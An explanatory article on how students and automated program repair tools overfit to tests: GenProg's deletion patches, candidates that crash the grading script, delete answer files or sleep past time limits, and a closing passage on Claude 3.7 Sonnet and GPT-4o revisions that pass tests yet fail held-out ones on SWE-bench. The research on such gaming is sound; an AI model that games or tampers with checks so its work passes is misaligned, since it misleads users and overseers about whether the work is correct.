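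Baker's later work suggests that gaming depends on the setting as well as the student. When teachers told students in classrooms to stop, the students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away, but students in a colleague's laboratory stopped when asked. Baker's group also catalogued 79 ways tutoring lessons can differ, and found that a combination of them predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming.

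*Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, provides stronger causal evidence from a randomised trial with seventh-grade pupils in ten American schools. Two of the trial's groups worked on the same 218 algebra problems. One could get hints and feedback immediately, while the other had to wait until the end of each problem set. Because pupils were assigned to groups at random, any average difference in learning beyond chance variation comes from the timing. There was no clear average difference, but this may hide opposite effects. Pupils who were unlikely to game learned more with immediate help, while those who were likely to game may have learned more when they had to wait.

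The second part of that result is less certain than the first. Nobody can observe whether a student in the delayed group would have abused immediate hints, so Vanacore and colleagues estimated each student's tendency to do so with a statistical model. If the pattern is real, restricting feedback for a whole class helps some students but harms others. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that blocking gaming for everyone could hurt the majority who use the help properly, and that students might find new loopholes.

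### Abuse or a lack of information?

Students who submit often may be abusing the grader, as many programming teachers believe, or they may be stuck and getting too little information to move on. Baniassad and colleagues write of students "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019) argue for the second explanation in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, and they tested it by varying the feedback instead of the submission rules.

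One study divided 46 students in a second programming course at Western Washington University among three lab sessions. All three groups could submit as often as they liked. The first group saw only what each test checked and whether their program passed. The second group also saw the expected output next to their program's actual output, and the third got hints about common mistakes as well. On the first assignment, the three groups scored 70, 95 and 95 per cent on average. By the third assignment, the gap between the first two groups had narrowed to about four points.

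The group with the least information submitted most often, especially in the last days before the deadline. These students had the same access to the grader as everyone else and did worse, which fits better with looking for help that the feedback didn't give them than with exploiting the grader, though their logs alone might suggest exploitation. Hints did not significantly change scores or the number of submissions. In a later comparison of 76 students, *Towards understanding the effective design of automated formative feedback for programming assignments* again found that seeing the gap between expected and actual output was critical to learning.

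The 2019 experiment is a better test of this question than the comparisons between semesters, because all the students took the same course at the same time. But each type of feedback went to only one lab session of 15 or 16 students, so any other difference between the sessions could have affected the result. The higher scores may also overstate what students learned, because expected outputs make tests easier to pass and students can hardcode them. Hao and colleagues recorded marks and submissions but not how students used the feedback. *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) reports a larger randomised comparison in a Python course, where students who submitted wrong code received a written hint, an AI-generated test that their program failed, or no AI feedback.

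*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), a study of an introductory programming course at five community colleges, found that students who checked the autograder's feedback more often tended to get higher scores. This suggests that frequent checking isn't mainly abuse, but students chose how often to check, so the more motivated ones may have both checked more and scored higher. The result also doesn't contradict the research on tutoring software, which counted only rapid, systematic guessing and misuse of hints as gaming. A student who reads a failed test, thinks about it and tries again is not gaming in that sense, even after 20 attempts, so the number of submissions alone cannot show whether a student is gaming.

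Each reading is probably right about some students. Penalizing submissions seems to make students more careful, which suggests that some had been submitting because it was easier than checking their own work. But the lower mean mark at British Columbia and the poor results of Hao and colleagues' first group suggest that other students may have relied on the feedback because they had no better way to find their mistakes. More informative feedback helps only these students, whereas a penalty discourages both groups from submitting.

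Critics of hidden tests argue that teachers hide tests out of fear of fraud, and that this hurts honest students. A student who doesn't know which input caused a failure can't reproduce the failure, and so can't use a debugger to find where the program goes wrong. In the leap-year assignment, a student who forgot the rule for century years would learn that something was wrong, but not that the program failed on the year 1900. The critics see widespread cheating as a sign that the exercises are too hard or seem pointless.

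The fear has some basis, since hardcoding was the trick Kratzke detected most often in courses that showed students the tests. But hiding the tests also affects students who would never hardcode an answer. The conflict is greatest when the same tests provide the feedback and the mark. A teacher can instead explain failures on some tests in full and keep others hidden for marking.

*Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity* (Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay, 2025) describes a mechanical engineering course at Texas A&M University that used both visible and hidden tests, with a growing share of hidden ones as the semester went on. Even the visible tests gave vague messages, such as that the code was not finding the correct root of an equation, because the teachers wanted students to find the cause themselves. The teachers also gave students a list of equations to try their code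 on.

Only six of the 177 students answered the survey about the course project, and four of them agreed that hidden tests had helped them learn to test and debug independently. Ten answered a second survey about individual assignments. Their opinions on hidden tests were more divided, and three complained about the vague messages. These are too few replies to establish whether hidden tests help. The course also allowed unlimited attempts, and Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay could not tell which students had thought about the feedback and which had kept trying until they got full marks.

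## Why do program repair tools produce patches that pass the tests but are wrong?

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, a repair tool that makes random changes to a faulty program until the tests pass. A student who resubmits until the autograder gives full marks usually has some idea of what the program should do, whereas GenProg works without any representation of that goal. Yet some of its patches would look like deliberate cheating if a student had written them. Repair tools developed after 2016 work quite differently, but GenProg and the other early tools are simple enough that researchers can trace a wrong patch back to its cause.

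### How GenProg searches for a patch

*Automatic Program Repair Using Genetic Programming* (Le Goues, 2013) explains the method with a fault in nullhttpd, a small web server. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to send data, such as a completed form. Each POST request states the length of its data, and nullhttpd reserves that much memory without checking the number. An attacker who states a negative length can crash the server or take control of it.

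```c
char *handle(Request r) {
    if (r.is_get)
        return send_page(r);
    if (r.is_post) {
        char *data = calloc(r.length, 1);  // unsafe if length is negative
        read_body(r, data);
        return data;
    }
    return NULL;
}
```

The human developer added a check before the memory is reserved, so that the function stops if the length is zero or less.

GenProg needs the source code and a test suite with at least one failing test and at least one passing test. Here, the failing test sends a POST request with a negative length, and a passing test fetches the home page.

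1. GenProg splits the program into numbered statements.
2. It estimates where the fault lies, a step called fault localisation. Statements that only the failing test executes get a weight of 1. Statements that passing tests also execute get a lower weight, often 0.1. GenProg leaves alone any statement that the failing test doesn't reach.
3. It creates a set of random patches, each of which is a short list of edits. For each edit, it picks a statement according to the weights and then deletes it, inserts another statement after it, or replaces it. Inserted statements are always copies of statements from elsewhere in the program.
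4. It applies each patch, compiles the program, runs the tests and calculates a score called the fitness.
5. It repeatedly draws a few patches at random and keeps the fittest of them. The surviving patches swap parts of their edit lists in pairs, and every patch gets one more random edit.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until a patch passes every test or time runs out. Finally, it removes any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

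Copying existing statements can fix a bug because programmers who forget a check in one place have often written it in another. In nullhttpd, a different function contains exactly the missing check, so GenProg can build a correct patch with a single insertion.

The fitness of a patch is a weighted count of passed tests:

fitness = w₁ × (tests that passed before and still pass) + w₂ × (tests that failed before and now pass).

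Le Goues typically sets w₂ to twice w₁. A patch that doesn't compile scores zero.

In the keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalls that when the team first tried GenProg on the nullhttpd server with five tests of normal behaviour, GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. This stopped the attack but also broke every online form. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

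### Why deleting code is the easiest way to pass

Fault localisation steers the search towards code that the tests barely check. A statement gets the full weight of 1 only if no passing test executes it, so GenProg can delete such a statement without making a passing test fail. In nullhttpd, the statements with full weight are the ones that handle POST requests.

Deletions are also much easier to find by chance than useful insertions. A deletion only has to hit the right place, while an insertion also needs the right statement. Suppose GenProg picks a certain place with probability p, chooses equally among the three kinds of edit, and has N statements it could copy there. Then

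P(deleting that statement) = p/3

P(inserting one particular statement there) = p/(3N).

If there are 1,000 statements to copy, GenProg tries deleting a given statement 1,000 times as often as it tries inserting a particular statement in the same place. It stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so a deletion that passes will usually end the search before GenProg finds a correct insertion.

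The fitness score does little to correct this. Suppose nullhttpd passes six tests, including one for an ordinary POST request, and that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The faulty program scores 6 and a correct patch scores 8. A patch that inserts the right check in the wrong place still scores 6, so its score doesn't show that it is close to correct. A patch that removes POST handling fails one old test but passes the new one, so it scores 5 + 2 = 7, and only patches that fail an old test can score between 6 and 8.

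Qi and colleagues argue that the search has no smooth gradient, because partial progress doesn't raise the score. For most of the defects they examined, the original program already passed every test but one. They argue that a genetic search can then easily turn into a random one. RSRepair, a tool that uses random search, supports this, as it reportedly finds patches faster than GenProg and with fewer attempts. Le Goues had recognised that a test gives only a coarse signal, because it records nothing between pass and fail, but expected genetic programming to cope well with a rough measure of fitness.

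### What happened to the 55 reported repairs

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects, at about $8 each. The defects came from eight open-source programs totaling about 5.1 million lines of code, including the PHP and Python interpreters. The team published the patches, the tests and the code that ran them, so Qi and colleagues could apply each patch, rerun the tests and compare the program's actual output with the expected output.

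Of the 414 patches, 304 gave wrong output on at least one test that they had supposedly passed. The other 110 were plausible and covered 18 of the 55 defects, but only five of these patches were correct, and they fixed just two defects.

Qi and colleagues traced the 304 false passes to errors in the checks. Libtiff, a set of tools for image files, had 78 test scripts, and 73 of them checked only the exit code, so a patched tool could pass even if it produced a ruined image or no image. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 were implausible.

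The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test program ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script that tested it. GenProg's test program also discarded the part of the result that records a crash. If the script crashed, the remaining part was 0 and the patch passed. Only 29 of the PHP patches were plausible, and they covered five of the 28 PHP defects that GenProg had reportedly fixed.

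Members of the same research group were developing rival repair tools, so their criticism deserves some scrutiny. However, they provide tests that expose the fault in every wrong patch they analysed, so other researchers can check most of the verdicts by running the programs. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program does, which suggests that the benchmark was flawed. Even without those, Long and Rinard credit GenProg with a correct patch for only one of the remaining 69.

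Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) found a similar problem in Java programs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, they tested three repair methods on 224 defects. Qi and colleagues report that the team examined 42 plausible patches by hand and considered only eight undoubtedly correct. In experiments on student programs, GenProg's patches also often failed tests that had not been used to generate them.

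### Programs that defeated the check itself

GenProg's developers already knew about the PHP patches that passed by crashing. Weimer had described them in the 2013 keynote, along with several other ways candidate programs had got past the tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, retells three of these stories.

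Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The patch exploited a weak test but did not alter the grader.

The second story is closer to grader tampering. The tests compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. After several generations, many clearly broken candidates suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran, and the comparison counted a missing file as a perfect match, so every other candidate benefited too. Weimer places this in the team's work on compiled programs. Lehman and colleagues trace it to Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution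 of Assembly Code* (2010), which applied the method to low-level machine instructions.

In the third, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg instead produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

These stories show that this can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising. Weimer is one of the paper's many co-authors, so the two accounts aren't independent. The evidence for the crashing PHP patches is stronger, because Qi and colleagues found the same flaw in the published code.

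Weimer also lists behaviour that brought no benefit. Some candidate programs shut down the command shell that had started them. Some used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself. Others sent developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team about spam. Random edits cause many kinds of accidents, and selection keeps the ones that score well. A program that deletes the answer file looks cunning mainly because people don't see the many accidents that were discarded.

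Weimer suggests catching such weaknesses in advance by asking whether a test would accept an empty program, one that never finishes, or one that always crashes. For example, an empty program passes any test that checks only that the output lacks a certain error message.

### Removing the feature that fails

Most of GenProg's wrong patches gave the wrong output on at least one test and were accepted because of faulty checks. But 110 patches were plausible, meaning they gave the expected output on every test, and 105 of those were still wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as a single deletion, or as inserting one statement that returns from a function or ends the program early. Many looked more complicated because GenProg had replaced or moved several statements without further changing the program's behaviour.

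A typical case involves a feature that only one test uses, and that test fails. Removing the feature makes the failure go away, and no other test notices its absence. Some of the consequences were serious:

- In libtiff, a check against overly large numbers was faulty. One test showed the check rejecting something it should have accepted, but no test required it to reject anything. The patches removed the check and brought back a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.
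- In the compiler fbc, an overly strict check prevented the program from writing past the end of a block of memory. The patches removed this protection too.
- Patches to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files that were not empty.
- Some patches to PHP and to the network tool Wireshark avoided memory errors by never releasing the memory, so the program could eventually run out.

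Some of these patches still had a use. Qi and colleagues point out that human developers also deal with difficult memory errors by no longer releasing memory. In the web server lighttpd, the patches removed a check that stopped the program when it found an unknown setting, so the server could at least start.

A person reading a patch that deletes functionality may not realise that it is wrong. An earlier experiment found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less puzzling now that they know most of the patches simply delete functionality. The experiment asked developers questions about maintaining the code, and there is no sign that any of them noticed the patches were incorrect.

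### A tool that can only remove code

If GenProg's successes were mostly deletions, a tool that did nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. It can delete a statement or block, make an `if` condition always true or always false, or force a function to return early. It tries these edits in a fixed order and accepts the first patch that gives the right output on every test.

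They repaired the faulty checks, ran Kali on all 105 defects, and compared it with GenProg, RSRepair and AE. AE is a related tool that tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects tried | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Defects originally reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
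| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion or early exit | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | All, by design |

Kali did at least as well as the more elaborate tools, even though it had to consider the whole program, while GenProg needed a developer to say which source file to change. Kali still had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect, while the other tools apparently had tens of thousands.

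Kali cannot write new logic, so it serves as a control for the whole benchmark. Its 27 plausible patches show how many of the defects a tool can get past the tests just by removing functionality. Deletion is occasionally correct, and for two of the defects the developers' own fix also just deleted an `if` statement. Even the wrong patches can help a programmer find the fault. By Qi and colleagues' classification, Kali produced only wrong patches for 24 defects, and for 13 of those it patched the same line that the developers changed.

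### What stronger tests changed

Qi and colleagues tested whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They repaired the faulty checks and added tests that exposed each wrong patch. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, with the same random starting point. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added one more test for each of those two defects, GenProg produced no patches.

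The stronger tests were an improvement, since a tool that reports failure is safer than one that removes a security check. But they did not expand the set of patches GenProg could build. The later tool SPR could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have built only three of those patches. Qi and colleagues also consider it possible that GenProg could build some correct patches but searched too inefficiently to find them.

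### More kinds of edit, more ways to be wrong

Giving a repair tool more kinds of edit lets it produce more correct patches, but also more wrong patches that pass the tests. SPR and its successor Prophet, for example, can add a condition to an existing `if` statement, make a statement run only under some condition, or replace one variable or constant with another.

The leap-year exercise shows how. Take a version that knows only the simple rule:

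```c
int is_leap(int year) {
    if (year % 4 == 0) return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose the function passes a test that requires 0 for 1999 but fails one that requires 0 for 1900. GenProg can delete the `if` statement, so that the function returns 0 for every year and passes both tests. If a third test requires 1 for 2004, GenProg can no longer find a patch by rearranging these statements, because 1900 and 2004 are both divisible by 4 and nothing in the function distinguishes them.

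SPR and Prophet can distinguish them. In their basic form, they build new conditions by comparing a variable with a value that it had while the failing test was running. Here that value is 1900, so they can change the condition to this:

```c
if (year % 4 == 0 && year != 1900) return 1;
```

The function now passes all three tests but is still wrong for 2100. A student who wrote this line would be hardcoding. The tool produces it because it takes its constants from the failing test. Its basic edits don't include the correct rule, because that rule requires remainders after division by 100 and 400.

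Long and Rinard measured how the number of wrong patches grows as the edits become more flexible. They let both tools search for up to 12 hours per defect and counted every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first. The table gives Prophet's results for the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one version of the search space. The richer conditions can also use "less than" and "greater than" and compare two variables.

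| | Plausible patches found | Of which correct | Plausible patches per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, basic conditions | 285 | 18 | 16 |
| PHP, richer conditions | 447 | 13 | 34 |
| Other programs, basic conditions | 2,564 | 7 | 366 |
| Other programs, richer conditions | 10,968 | 6 | 1,828 |

For the programs other than PHP, richer conditions more than quadrupled the number of plausible patches but slightly reduced the number of correct ones, because testing the extra candidates used up time. PHP, with its much larger test suite, did far better. For three of the PHP defects, the tests rejected every wrong patch the tools tried.

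Long and Rinard also enlarged the search space by letting the tools change more parts of the program and use more complicated replacement values. The largest version contained a correct patch for 24 defects, up from 19 in the basic version, but the number of defects for which Prophet's first plausible patch was correct fell from 15 to six. For 11 of the other 18 defects, Prophet found a wrong patch first, and for seven it ran out of time. Enlarging the search space can therefore reduce the number of correct patches a tool delivers, unless the tool has some way other than the tests to tell good patches from bad ones.

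### How the available edits shape the gaming

All these tools had the same goal, to pass every test, but they reached it in different ways because they could make different changes.

| What the tool or program could do | Resulting way to pass |
|---|---|
| Delete statements or copy existing ones (GenProg) | Remove the feature that fails |
| Only remove code or skip it (Kali) | Remove the feature that fails |
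| Compare variables with values from the failing test (SPR, Prophet) | Make an exception for the tested input |
| Run the script that judges it (patched PHP) | Crash the script, which counts as a pass |
| Delete files while running (compiled programs) | Delete the correct answers |

The entry for SPR and Prophet is inferred from how these tools build conditions. Long and Rinard count the wrong patches but don't say how many are exceptions of this kind. The entry for GenProg is much better supported, since 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to removing functionality.

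Kratzke detected hardcoding more often than any other trick among students, who can type in any answer that the feedback shows them. GenProg usually can't hardcode an answer because it cannot write a new constant or change part of a statement. It can return a test's expected answer only if the program already contains a statement that does so.

Tampering with the grader was easier for GenProg than for the students. The two students who injected a grade had to learn the format in which the autograder read its results. GenProg could tamper without any such knowledge because its candidate programs ran with access to the files and scripts used to judge them, and it could try thousands of random changes without penalty.

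## Do students and repair tools overfit to the same tests?

Kratzke's students worked on short Java exercises, while GenProg worked on large open-source projects. Because the programs and tests were so different, it is hard to tell whether students and tools overfit for the same reasons. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) compared students and tools on the same tasks in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They gave repair tools faulty programs that students had written in an introductory C course, then scored the tools' patches and the students' own later versions on tests that neither group had used.

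### One course, two sets of tests

The programs come from a course at the University of California, Davis, with about 200 students. Students could upload their code to an autograder called GradeBot as often as they liked, without penalty. GradeBot ran the instructor's tests and reported only how many tests there were and how many the program passed. Each student's grade depended on the number of tests passed by their last upload before the deadline.

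Smith and colleagues collected every upload that passed at least one test in a suite and failed at least one other. The resulting dataset, IntroClass, has 998 faulty programs from six assignments, along with each student's final version. About 95 per cent of the failures were wrong outputs, and the rest were crashes, other errors and programs that ran too long.

Each assignment has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, dividing the possible inputs into kinds and testing one of each. Smith and colleagues generated most of the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's code to find inputs that reach its different parts. The generated tests cover every branch of the instructor's own solution, so each decision in its code is tested both ways. The main experiment used the instructor's tests to produce patches and kept the generated ones as held-out tests.

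The table shows the six assignments. The last column gives the number of programs that GenProg patched when given all the instructor's tests, as reported by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*.

| Assignment | Instructor's tests | Generated tests | Programs failing some of the instructor's tests | Programs GenProg patched |
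|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum of a text | 6 | 10 | 29 | 8 |
| Digits of a number | 6 | 10 | 91 | 30 |
| Letter grade from a score | 9 | 9 | 226 | 2 |
| Median of three numbers | 7 | 6 | 168 | 108 |
| Smallest of four numbers | 8 | 8 | 155 | 120 |
| Number of vowels in a text | 6 | 10 | 109 | 19 |
| Total | 42 | 53 | 778 | 287 |

Four in five of the patched programs come from two assignments, *median* and *smallest*, so the GenProg results mostly reflect exercises in comparing a few numbers.

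Students and tools had different information. The students had the written assignment, and according to Le Goues and colleagues, they could also enter an input into a reference program and see the right output. The tools had neither, but they could run the tests and see which ones failed, while students saw only a total. GenProg does not read a test's input or expected output.

### How the patches did on held-out tests

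Smith and colleagues tested GenProg and RSRepair, the random-search tool, which they call by its original name, TrpAutoRepair. Each tool tried to repair the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. For each program, it made 20 attempts with the full test suite and 20 each with random samples of about a quarter, half and three quarters of the suite, or 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg patched 466 of the programs at least once and RSRepair patched 444.

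All these patches passed every test the tool had used. The median GenProg patch passed only 75 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. For RSRepair, the median was also 75 per cent and the mean was 72.1 per cent. For AE, which Smith and colleagues tested less thoroughly, the median was 50 per cent. Each assignment had six to ten held-out tests, so one extra failure lowers a patch's score by 10 to 17 percentage points, and small differences between the tools mean little.

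A low score doesn't prove that the patch did damage, because the faulty program may have failed the same tests before. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared each program's held-out test scores before and after the repair. RSRepair tended to break more than it fixed in programs that had already passed most of the instructor's tests. This is partly because a patch to a nearly correct program can break more tests than it can fix. If the program passes nine of ten held-out tests, the patch can fix at most one but could break nine.

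The evidence on GenProg is less consistent. Smith and colleagues warn that it also endangers nearly correct programs, but their trend line shows that, on average, it broke more than it fixed in programs that had passed less than 75 per cent of the instructor's tests and made almost no difference to better ones. Neither pattern gives a programmer much reason to accept a patch just because it passes the tests.

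Patches did better on the held-out tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. This trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains little of the variation between patches. The full suites had only six to nine tests, and a quarter of a suite could be only two or three.

### Why the generated tests led to worse patches

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites. The tools now used the generated tests to produce patches, and the instructor's tests were held out. The patches did much worse. Let X be the held-out score of a patch produced with the instructor's tests, and Y the score of one produced with the generated tests. Smith and colleagues measured the difference with a statistic called Cliff's delta,

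δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

which was above 0.5 for both tools. If there were no ties, a value of 0.5 would mean that X is higher in three out of four comparisons.

Swapping the suites changes both the tests the tools use and the tests that score the patches. If the instructor's tests are harder to pass, patches will score lower on them whichever tests the tools used, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much worse the patches were. But one of the paper's examples shows how the generated tests could mislead a tool.

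The assignment is to return the median of three numbers, which is the middle one when they are in order. One student's program works except when the third number is the median and the first is the largest. In that case, it ends without returning an answer. GenProg produced several patches for it using the generated tests. Here are the student's program and two of the patches, with shorter variable names.

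```c
// The student's faulty program
int med(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
}

// Patch 1
int med(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b < a) return c;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
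    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
}

// Patch 2
int med(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
    else return c;
}
```

All three programs give the right answer on nine of the 13 tests. These are the other four:

| Input | Whose test | Median | Faulty program | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
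|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | Generated | 1 | No answer | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | Instructor's | 6 | No answer | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | Instructor's | 6 | 6 | 8 (wrong) | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | Instructor's | 6 | 6 | 2 (wrong) | 6 |

The faulty program passes five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. Patch 1 passes all the generated tests but only five of the instructor's, so it made the program worse by the instructor's tests.

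Patch 1 treats the third number as the median whenever the second is smaller than the first and the first and third are different. Only one generated test, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first. Its median is the third number, so the generated suite doesn't contradict this rule. The instructor's suite has three tests where the second number is smaller than the first, and the median is in a different position in each.

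Three different numbers can come in six orders. The instructor's tests cover all six, but the generated tests cover only three, even though they reach every branch of the instructor's solution. A student's program can have different branches, so tests that cover a correct program thoroughly may miss the student's mistakes. The instructor's tests have a gap too, since none of them has exactly two equal numbers.

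Patch 2 passes all 13 tests and is correct for every input. It keeps the student's checks for equal numbers, which are right because if two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median. The other checks cover five of the six possible orders of three different numbers, and the added line covers the sixth. The patch gives the same answers as the program the student eventually wrote. Smith and colleagues present it as flawed because they call the checks for equal numbers incorrect. GenProg produced both patches from the same program and the same tests, and only the random starting point differed.

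### Why shrinking patches and voting didn't help

Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after its last step, which removes unnecessary edits, and found no significant difference in how they did on held-out tests, even though a shorter patch has less room for special treatment of the tested inputs. RSRepair makes only one edit per patch, and its patches also overfit. Patch 1 in the median example helps explain why, because it changes very little code but affects every input whose second number is smaller than its first.

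They also tried combining patches. For each program with at least three successful GenProg runs, they ran all the patched versions on an input and took the most common answer. Voting works well if the versions make independent mistakes. If three versions are each right with probability p, independently of one another, at least two of them are right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.75, this is about 0.84. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, voting leaves the result at 0.75.

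Voting did not significantly improve the patches GenProg produced with the instructor's tests. Smith and colleagues conclude that the patches were too similar. This is plausible, because every version started from the same faulty program, drew on the same statements and had to pass the same tests. Voting did improve the patches RSRepair produced with the generated tests, but only negligibly.

### How the students' own fixes compared

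The students also overfit. Their final programs often failed held-out tests, but Smith and colleagues show the results only in charts, without percentages.

The counts of faulty programs give a rough idea of how often this happened during the students' work. Of the 998 programs, 778 failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. The other 220 are in the dataset because they failed some but not all of the generated tests, so they must have passed either all of the instructor's tests or none. A program that gets some inputs right is unlikely to fail every one of the instructor's tests, so most of the 220 probably passed them all. The students who wrote those programs would have seen a full score from GradeBot even though the programs were still wrong.

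It is harder to say whether students overfit less than the tools, because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, automated repair does no worse than novices. In the main text, both tools had a lower mean and median than the students, but the differences were not statistically significant. According to a caption, GenProg's mean was slightly better than the students'.

The caption probably survived from an earlier version of the paper, a 2015 technical report also titled *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* There, GenProg's patches had a mean of 83.5 per cent and a median of 83.3 per cent on the held-out tests. The students' mean was slightly lower, but their median was higher. The difference between GenProg and the students was statistically significant but negligible in size, and according to the abstract, repair tools could outperform novices under the right conditions. GenProg's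 mean is almost 15 points lower in the published paper. The published dataset has only 16 more programs that fail the instructor's tests, which is far too few to explain the drop.

Both versions report that the students' results varied more than the tools'. This is how the students could have a higher median but a lower mean in the technical report, because a few very poor programs lower the mean a lot but barely affect the median. The published text puts the students ahead on both measures.

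"No worse" is still too strong, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. Yuriy Brun, who co-wrote the paper, reports the same result in his lecture *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), where the summary says that novices don't significantly beat repair tools. Both statements are compatible with a modest advantage for the students.

The two groups' scores also measure slightly different things. A tool's patch counts only if it passes every test the tool was given, whereas some students' final programs still failed some of the instructor's tests. If Smith and colleagues included those programs, some of the students' poor results would reflect unfinished work rather than overfitting, which could also explain part of the wider variation. But the students had advantages the tools lacked, including the written assignment, the reference program and the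 freedom to rewrite everything. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem unfair to the tools, but point out that people, unlike a mechanical search, can become fixated on a wrong idea.

*Evolution vs. Intelligent Design in Program Patching* (Brun, Barr and colleagues, 2013) had favoured the students more clearly. GenProg's patches, produced using generated tests, often failed a second suite based on the specification, while the students' own patches tended to pass it. But the second suite appears to be the one GradeBot used. If so, only the students had used it to improve their programs. The 2015 comparison is fairer because it scores both groups on tests that neither had used.

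### Overfitting to a number

Unlike Kratzke's students, the Davis students saw only how many tests they had passed, so they had no expected results to copy, but their programs still overfit. The students could have guessed likely inputs and looked up the answers in the reference program, though Smith and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

For the tools, the cause is fairly clear. A search that tries many programs and keeps the first one that passes gives wrong programs many chances to pass by luck. Suppose that each candidate has a 2 per cent chance of being a wrong program that passes all the tests. If the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one of k candidates is such a program is

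1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ.

The probability is 2 per cent for a single candidate. In Le Goues and colleagues' results, GenProg ran the tests about 59 times on average before it found a patch for a median program. With 59 candidates, the probability rises to about 70 per cent. The tool needs only the pass or fail result for each candidate, and it has no intention to deceive anyone.

A student does the same thing on a smaller scale by changing `<` to `<=`, uploading the program and keeping the change if the score rises. Smith and colleagues note that students' approaches range from careful reasoning to random search. Other students may have misunderstood the assignment and stopped when GradeBot reported a full score. The study shows that students can overfit to tests they cannot read, but it does not show how much of this the score caused, because it had no comparison group that worked without one.

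A later experiment with language models had a similar result. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revise code that failed a test. In one version, the models received only a pass or fail result. They got 30 revisions to pass, but 19 of these failed the benchmark's held-out tests. The models had also generated the tests used for the revisions, so some of those failures may be due to poor tests rather than the revisions.

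### What small programs and novice authors limit

Smith and colleagues chose small programs because they needed many bugs and two thorough test suites for each assignment. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long, so the rates of overfitting may not hold for larger software. In a 20-line function, most tests run much of the same code, so deleting a feature is more likely to make a test fail than in a large project. Small programs also give GenProg fewer statements to copy. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools more code to copy from, the tools didn't produce more patches or overfit less.

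The students were beginners, and more experienced programmers might check unusual cases before trusting a full score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how repair tools would compare with professionals.

The dataset also has fewer distinct bugs than faulty submissions. Autorepair Benchmark Suite's *IntroClass ReadMe*, which uses a slightly different count, lists 1,143 faulty submissions, of which only 572 are unique. Students often uploaded the same code more than once, and the dataset keeps the copies to reflect how often novices make each mistake. The submissions come from 259 repositories, each containing one student's work on one assignment. Statistical tests that treat every submission as independent will make the results look more certain than they are. This matters little for the large difference between the two test suites, but more for the weaker trends.

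## Did stronger tests or language models end overfitting in program repair?

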